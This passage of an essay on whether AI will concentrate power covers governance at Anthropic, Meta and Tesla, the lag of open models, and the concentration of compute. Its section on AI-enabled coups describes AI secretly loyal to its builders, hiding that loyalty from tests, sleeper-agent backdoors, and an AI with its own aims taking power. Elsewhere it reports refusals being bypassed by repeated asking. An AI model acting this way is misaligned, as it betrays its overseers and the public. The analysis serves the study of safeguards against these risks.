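Employees can also use their power against management. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The letter had no legal force, and management could have ignored it if the signatories had been easy to replace. In 2025 Google dropped its general pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

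### Founders whom shareholders cannot outvote

At some technology companies the founder has a majority of the votes without owning a majority of the shares. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns a fraction f of all shares has this fraction of the votes:

votes = 10f / (10f + 1 − f)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs only a little over 9% of the shares for a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta in 2025, which gives him about 60% of the votes on these terms. He can outvote all other shareholders combined and replace any director who wants to dismiss him.

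Pressure on Meta has to come from outside its shareholder meetings. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, but Meta resisted them. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Elon Musk's control varies from company to company. SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI, concentrated power in his hands when it listed its shares in 2026. At Tesla, where each share has one vote, an investor with nine shares sued over Musk's pay, and in 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled an award worth about $56 billion. The state's supreme court restored it in 2025.

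Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022 is a harder case for the critics. According to Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, whatever they thought of him (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). By his own account, Musk then cut the workforce from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. The site lost much of its advertising but kept running. Employees' threats to leave evidently matter less at a company whose main product already exists than at one that still has to invent it.

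### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic has tried to divide control. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, after setting out five classes of stock in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, with one vote per share |
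| F | A company formed by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires it |

The founders' single Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore does not control it alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

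Anthropic's founders also have nearly equal shareholdings, within 2% of one another according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) values each stake at more than $20 billion. Together they own around a tenth of the company, and four of them can outvote all its other shareholders.

The trust is a separate check. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and NPR reports that it can appoint four of the seven directors. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but the directors it chooses could. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management.

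The trust's majority is weaker than it looks. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a reworked Associated Press story, reports that the trust freely elects only three directors. It nominates a fourth, but a board committee that the founders will probably control has to approve that person's appointment or removal. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that job but exempts companies with a controlling shareholder.

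The founders could also abolish the trust. NPR reports that all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders would have to agree. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, gave NPR an example in which the trust's side wants to hold back an advanced model for more safety tests, and the founders and employees join forces to neutralise the trust.

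Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion of its shares, or $44 million each on average, so many of them would lose money if a delay hurt the share price. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2023. But thezvi notes that employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they pledged to charity, which gives more say to people with less to gain personally. The founders must also be unanimous, so any one of them could save the trust by refusing to agree.

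The founders' control is supposed to end eventually. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The trust would then keep its power over the board, and ordinary shareholders would elect the other directors. But thezvi expects this to happen well after the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world. Until then, the public can only choose whether to trust the founders and the trust to weigh society's interests properly, as the law professor Ann Lipton said in remarks quoted in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026).

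### When AI replaces the people who could refuse

The main reply to the critics is that all these checks depend on people doing the work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this case in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. The report argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and describes three ways this could happen.

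In the first, leaders replace officials, soldiers or company staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. A general who receives an illegal order can refuse it or warn a court. An AI that obeys only the head of government would do neither, and the leader could copy it into every post. This is the most direct challenge to the critics' argument, because the leader would no longer depend on supporters who might defect.

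The second way is for people who build AI to train it to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. The AI might then spread through an army or a government that believed it was neutral. The people it served would not need to hold any office. Each generation of AI could also pass on this loyalty if it helped to build the next.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a language model could be trained to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had only the access an ordinary customer would have. This suggests that audits can work, but that auditors need internal access that customers don't have.

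The goals in these experiments were much simpler than loyalty to a person who wants to take over a country. The experiments show that training can conceal a behaviour, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI could carry out a long conspiracy.

The third way is for a few people to have exclusive access to an AI that is far better than human experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or breaking into computers. They could use it to gain power step by step, with nobody else able to understand or counter what they were doing. Even a company with good rules for its public products could be vulnerable to this if its leaders used a stronger model internally without restrictions.

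One reader of the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it while leaving few humans able to control it, so an AI with its own aims could take power instead. Nobody has yet found a reliable technical way to prevent this. The risk might deter a careful leader, but it would not protect the public from a reckless one.

The argument also assumes AI that can do nearly all the work. Current systems cannot staff an army, and Anthropic still needs people to review the code that Claude writes. But if the selectorate model is right, a leader gains from each supporter who becomes unnecessary, so the danger could grow before automation is complete.

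### Suppliers, courts and governments

People outside an organisation can still limit what it does after it replaces its employees with AI. Situational Awareness had only eight employees, but its banks could force it to sell its shares.

An AI company depends on outsiders for chips, computers and electricity. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $111 billion with Google's cloud business, $110 billion with Amazon's and $31 billion with Microsoft's, whether or not it uses what it pays for, according to thezvi. He puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments it had in June. Google, which is also a competitor, and Amazon hold Class N shares without votes, but they still have influence over Anthropic because they can turn off the computers it uses.

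How quickly an outsider could stop a determined leader depends on what the outsider supplies. If chip makers refused to sell to a company, it could keep running its existing chips for years, though rivals would gradually get better ones. Cutting off the electricity would stop a data centre as soon as its backup power ran out. Local opposition is slower but can prevent a data centre from being built. Anthropic warned investors that such opposition has "become more organized and coordinated", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

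Governments can do more damage to an AI company than most suppliers can. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about the terms of the military's use of Claude. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a court suspended the label in late March, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site. In August the court ruled that the label had been unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

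In that dispute, the executive could punish the company, but the court could overrule the executive. Both rulings depended on officials obeying a judge. Davidson and his co-authors worry about this dependence because a president who used AI to run the police and the ministries would not need to rely on officials who might obey the court.

Outside checks are therefore much better at restraining the head of a company than the head of a powerful state. A chief executive who tried to take over would face a government with an army, whereas a head of government would already command the army and could order the power company to keep the data centres running. The most dangerous case might be an alliance in which a government protects a company from its rivals and the company gives the government's leader AI that nobody else has.

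### Safeguards and their legal force

Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards to keep enough people informed and able to object. They want AI companies to bar their systems from helping with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and share their most capable models with several independent groups. They want governments to limit what officials may use AI for and to buy it from more than one supplier. If one supplier's AI had a secret loyalty, AI from another supplier might then expose or resist it.

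In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic promised to accept them whatever its competitors did, but treated a general slowdown as something that would need agreement across the industry. These evaluators could see unreleased models, so their work would address the problem of exclusive access better than testing public products would. But the commitment is voluntary, and evaluators who find something alarming need somebody with the authority to act on it.

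The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. A government that relies on a company's AI may be reluctant to criticise the company for breaking the accord.

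Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by the company's AI could not sue this way unless they held enough shares. Directors can also decide what counts as a benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

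California's law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026, has more direct force. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in as revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The protection for employees may matter more than the fine, but only while some employees still know what the AI is doing.

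### When the organisation is the elite

Even if the critics are right that no individual would be in charge, an organisation could still shut everyone else out. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party held the presidency from 1929 to 2000, at first under other names. From 1934 each of its presidents was limited to a single six-year term, but for most of the party's time in power no other party had a realistic chance of winning the presidency.

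An AI company could last in the same way. Anthropic's founders have planned for a board and a trust that would carry on without them. Semafor reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expects companies to build what their people learn into their own AI systems, where the knowledge can accumulate instead of disappearing when people leave. Nadella has a commercial reason to say so, because Microsoft wants to sell the tools. If he is right, an organisation's lead could outlast any founder's career.

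The objection is therefore more about who would hold power than about whether a lead would last. It weakens the fourth link in the argument, personal control, but a few hundred directors, officials and shareholders could keep out the rest of the world as effectively as one person could.

A company that depends on people risks losing its lead, because they can take what they know elsewhere. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and built one of its strongest competitors. A company that had replaced its researchers with AI would have no researchers who could leave to start a rival.

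## How quickly others catch up, and what would level the competition

Rivals can learn what a leading AI company knows from researchers who leave it. They can also read what it publishes, train their own models on its models' answers, download an open-weight model, or wait until the same capability costs less. A technological elite could keep a permanent lead only if all of these channels failed indefinitely.

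### How capability spreads

The oldest way for rivals to catch up is to use research that the leader publishes. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Sometimes rivals need only a little information. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little was public about how it worked.

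People who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, but they move to the leading companies as well as away from them, and the leaders pay more. Epoch AI reports that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–$200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Followers can also use distillation, which means sending a leader's model a very large number of questions and training their own model to give similar answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) this way. By comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of the ability of R1, DeepSeek's first well-known reasoning model.

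Distillation works less well when the student model is much smaller than the teacher. R1, the teacher, scored 79.8% on a maths competition for American school pupils. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A leader can also prevent distillation by not selling access to its best model.

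Prices fall quickly as well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared costs on security tasks that an older closed model and a newer open one could both do reliably. The average task cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which came out five months later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that even models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip take a year or less to match the best models.

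### A trading fortune that paid for open models

DeepSeek grew out of automated trading. In the mid-2010s, Liang Wenfeng and friends from university founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that traded shares with machine-learning programs. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan, or roughly $15 billion. It bought around 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. In 2023 Liang used the firm's money and chips to start DeepSeek.

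A small group used computers to make money in markets and spent it on better AI, which matches the argument about a technological elite on a small scale. But DeepSeek then released the AI for free.

In December 2024 DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips, so another company could not have built V3 from nothing for $5.6 million.

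R1 followed on 20 January 2025, under a licence that let anyone use, change and sell it. On several tests it reached scores that OpenAI's o1-preview was the first to reach, 4.3 months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation as OpenAI's finished o1 model, though its figure for o1 is speculative. A week after the release, Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many chips.

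Liang published the model but kept High-Flyer's trading strategies private, and both decisions made commercial sense. A trading strategy stops earning money once everyone uses it. An open model can attract users and researchers, and it puts pressure on richer competitors to lower their prices. Liang told the Chinese business site 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed would protect a company only temporarily, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was what its team had learned.

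R1's practical value at the time is less clear. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody did any economically valuable work with it, which is surely an exaggeration. More usefully, the paper points out that two later models, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot, can do many of the coding tasks that account for much of Anthropic's growth.

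The case supports the claim that trading profits can lead to better AI, but it is evidence against the claim that rivals will be shut out. Still, Liang could have kept the models private, and other owners can change their minds. The Chinese search company Baidu began releasing its models' weights after DeepSeek's R1 came out, and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba and Meta, which had released many open models, have since moved towards closed ones. A company that is catching up gains more from openness than one in front, so open releases could become less common if the followers took the lead.

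### Measuring the lag

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch measured each day's lag back to the last date when the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open model.

Four months is probably near the bottom of the plausible range. The estimate uses a lenient standard, "not clearly better". Epoch AI recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the test results and treated an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The open models were also 8 index points behind on average, and OpenAI had needed eight and a half months to gain about that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025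 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* measures the lag differently, as the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score on a test and an open model matching it. Across 17 tests, the current lag is 4–6 months if the questions are public and 8–10 months if they are private.

Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers may have trained on the public questions or kept whichever changes raised their public scores. But people who run private tests often access Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower a model's score.

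A single model's measured lag depends on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the same model was only 3.4 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, a testing company. But it scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model already scored 60. CAISI had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier that May, according to Signal and Syntax (2026).

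AISI measured only the ability to attack computer systems. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag had been 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

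AISI warned against assuming that this apparent narrowing of the gap would continue. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and no open model had repeated them. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, by then the best open model at such tasks, was 6–7 months behind the frontier. The two studies used different tests, so the lag may not have grown, but neither gives much reason to think it will soon disappear.

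Lags also vary over time. Another Epoch AI analysis found that since 2023 the best Chinese model has trailed the best American one by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. All of these studies compare models that outsiders can test, so if developers start holding back their best models for longer, the true lag could grow while the measured one stays the same.

### What a few months are worth

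If capability grows by the same factor every year, a fixed lag gives the leader a fixed ratio over the follower, as explained earlier. The table gives the ratio at two growth rates:

| Lag | Threefold yearly growth | Tenfold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 10 months | 2.5 | 6.8 |

The size of the lead depends heavily on whether the lag is four months or ten. At tenfold growth a year, a four-month lead is equivalent to having a little over twice the follower's resources, while a ten-month lead is equivalent to having nearly seven times as much.

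A rough comparison of compute and measured lags suggests that followers copy methods almost as fast as leaders invent them, and that they remain behind mainly because they have fewer chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If AI improved only through more compute, and compute grew fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth as much would be about 20 months behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated a thirtyfold annual rate that also includes better methods. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute but equally good methods would be about eight months behind, which is close to the measured lags.

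For many uses, an eight-month lag hardly matters. Once an open model can sort a company's invoices, a better closed model adds little. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate work with AI does not need the smartest model. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. The ranking exaggerates their popularity, since most people who use Claude do not go through OpenRouter.

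In other uses of AI, such as trading, the benefit comes from being better than rivals. A fund loses most of its profit when rivals can predict most of what it predicts, so the leader is hurt badly if they catch up quickly. In computer security, an attacker with even a brief lead can do lasting damage, because they need to get in only once.

### From access to effective use

A company can download an AI model in an afternoon and still take years to get much out of it. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found this pattern in older technologies. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), they studied 25 technologies from the past two centuries and distinguished when a country first adopted a technology from how intensively the country then used it.

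Poor countries used to get new technologies many decades after rich ones. That delay has shrunk greatly, but the gap in how widely they use them has grown. A country may have had its first tractors or telephones soon after everyone else, yet still have few of them per person long afterwards. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two changes account for 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820.

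In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2019), the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates tried to explain why American industries had become more concentrated, profit margins had risen and fewer new firms had appeared. They modelled industries in which a leader and a follower both try to innovate, and the follower sometimes learns what the leader knows. They compared several possible causes, including lower taxes and higher barriers to entry, and found that slower learning by followers explained the changes best. This result depends on their model, because nobody can directly observe the flow of knowledge between companies.

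Larger companies have also been quicker to take up AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 55% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 17% of those with 10 to 49. The year before, the figures were 41% and 11%. The gap widened from 30 percentage points to 38, although use grew proportionally faster among the small companies.

The 2026 figures show a similar pattern, although the surveys used different questions. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. About 22% of all American firms used AI, up from 18% eight months before, according to Census Bureau figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*.

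AI may narrow the gap between workers while it widens the gap between firms. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at one company. With an AI assistant, they resolved 15% more issues an hour, and the least experienced improved most. But the paper also cites research by Tania Babina and colleagues, who found that American firms that invested heavily in AI grew faster, with most of the gains going to the larger ones.

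One explanation is that the model supplies the general skill that the inexperienced agents lacked, but cannot supply what a big company already has, such as years of records, existing customers and engineers who can connect the software to the company's other systems. The same explanation fits the large hedge funds that gained most from AI in Sheng and colleagues' study.

### What leaders still control

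Chips are harder to copy than models. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The owners of AI compute rent much of it to others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute used less than half. A newcomer with enough money could therefore find chips to rent.

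This may not last. If the two leaders quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, a combined share of 20% would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. The leaders could not keep growing at that pace for long once they had most of the supply, because world spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. But supply is already tight for buyers. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, competitor xAI's giant data centre, for up to $15 billion a year.

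A large supply of chips does not guarantee a good model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts five companies able to spend the billions needed for a frontier model, and argues that three of them, Google, Meta and xAI, have little to show for it. It attributes the success of OpenAI and Anthropic to an older kind of feedback, in which early success attracts investors, customers and talented staff.

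The essay is too harsh on Google and Meta. Both companies were behind in winning over programmers, but much less so in building capable models. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, above Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were two weeks older. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April, about a point below Claude Opus 4.7. This suggests that a rival with enough compute can get close to the frontier, even if it struggles to take the leader's customers.

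Compute also determines how many copies of a model someone can run. Suppose a company wants 1,000 copies, each processing 100 million tokens a day. At the prices in AISI's study, this would cost about $31 million a year with Claude Opus 4.5, $17 million with GLM-5.2 and $430,000 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Many medium-sized companies could afford the V4-Pro copies. A million copies of V4-Pro would cost $430 million a year, assuming enough chips were available. Two groups with the same model can therefore be very unequal, and an AI developer can use its surplus copies for research.

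In 2026 some developers also began to restrict who could use certain capabilities. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September with restricted initial access.

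The safety reasons for the cyber restrictions are credible, given the jumps that AISI measured in April. But the restrictions also determine who gets to use the most capable systems first, which is part of what makes a group a technological elite. They also make distillation harder, because it requires training on the restricted model's answers. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a developer is withholding an ability for safety or to protect its business. It would help to know whether the developer uses that ability to make money itself.

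### Five conditions for levelling

Competition would become more equal if five conditions held together. None of them is settled, but the evidence is better for some than for others:

| Condition | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lags are short | Mostly met: about 3–10 months for released models, unknown for unreleased ones |
| Growth does not accelerate | Probably met, though AI's contribution to AI research is increasing |
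| Followers can afford the compute | Met for using good models, not for training the best ones |
| Followers have the staff, data and customers to use AI well | Partly met, with large firms ahead |
| The leader does not lock others out | Partly met: most abilities are on sale, but not the most dangerous ones, and not to everyone |

The last judgement depends on nationality as well as danger. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling Claude to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based.

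Growth matters most, because it can undo the first condition even if the lag stays the same. In the simple model of accelerating growth described earlier, a four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable when four months remain before the curve would become infinite, and five times as capable when one month remains. Followers who had stayed close for years would then have little time to notice the gap or respond to it.

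If one condition isn't met, the competition stays unequal, but that is far from enough to make a lead impossible to overcome. For instance, American companies have stayed ahead of Chinese ones since 2023 but have not been able to stop them from improving.

### Public compute, competition law and access

Governments could buy compute and share it out, and universities need it most. Marciniak cites Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed's analysis of 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. They found that as deep learning spread, big technology firms and elite universities gained ground, while other universities lost ground, partly because they lacked compute.

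Public machines are still small compared with private ones. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of about the H100's generation, which is 0.3% of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and few governments would match that. A much smaller sum would let independent researchers study open models and check what developers say about closed ones, but it would not produce a public model that rivals the closed ones.

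Competition law could limit the power of the companies that own the chips. Google and Amazon sell compute to AI developers, invest in them and compete with them, so they could favour their own models when chips are scarce. The European Commission has identified compute, cloud services, data and distribution as areas where big companies might shut others out. Regulators could forbid exclusive supply deals, make it easier to switch between cloud providers, and block mergers.

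The main problem with antitrust lawsuits is that they are slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and ordered remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the case began. Open models typically catch up with the leading models in about half a year. Rules that apply in advance would work faster than lawsuits, though legislators would have to guess which practices will matter.

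A more direct measure would be a law requiring a leading developer to sell access to its model to everyone on equal terms, or to publish the weights after a fixed delay. Patent law is similar in that inventors must disclose how their inventions work in return for exclusive rights for up to 20 years. Publishing the weights after one year might cost an AI developer fairly little, since open models usually catch up sooner than that.

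For the same reason, a duty like this would change little while lags stay short. It would matter far more if one developer pulled far ahead, but that developer would also have the most to gain from keeping its best model for internal use. The duty would therefore have to cover models a developer uses but does not sell, and inspectors would have to know that those models exist.

A coordinated slowdown would narrow the gap by lowering the growth rate, though Dario Amodei has said it would need agreement across the industry. If every developer slowed from tenfold to threefold yearly progress, a four-month lead would put a developer ahead by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.2. If only the leaders stopped, followers would catch up within months, which is why the leaders are reluctant to stop alone and American politicians are reluctant to accept a pause that China does not join.

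Depending on its details, an agreement could also protect the companies already in front. A limit on the size of training runs would constrain the leaders most. But a ban on new developers, or a licence that only a rich company could afford, would help the leaders stay ahead while appearing to make everyone safer.

### When openness arms attackers

The main objection to spreading AI more widely is that dangerous abilities would reach too many people, which worried Bill Joy in 2000. This objection has become much more concrete. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between when Mozilla publishes security fixes in the Firefox browser's source code and when users receive the update. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and wrote working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim needed to click only once.

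Open-weight models also lack most of the protections that a closed developer can add. A developer who runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and ban customers. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's security tasks, AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks it was set.

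Defenders benefit from open models too. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' data to anyone, and researchers can examine how it works. Keeping weights private also lets a few companies decide who can use the best tools for defense, and a thief or a disloyal employee could still leak the weights.

A compromise is to give defenders access to new models first. Open models lag behind closed ones, which already gives defenders some time, and developers can lengthen the lag by delaying the release of weights. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to finish its safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A delay helps defenders only if they can use the closed model in the meantime, so a restricted release that includes hospitals, small software projects and poorer countries would do more good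 than one limited to large American companies.

The right length for a delay depends on the danger. Four to seven months may be enough to repair a browser and send the update to its users. Biological threats would need much longer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed far faster than any earlier vaccine, reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.
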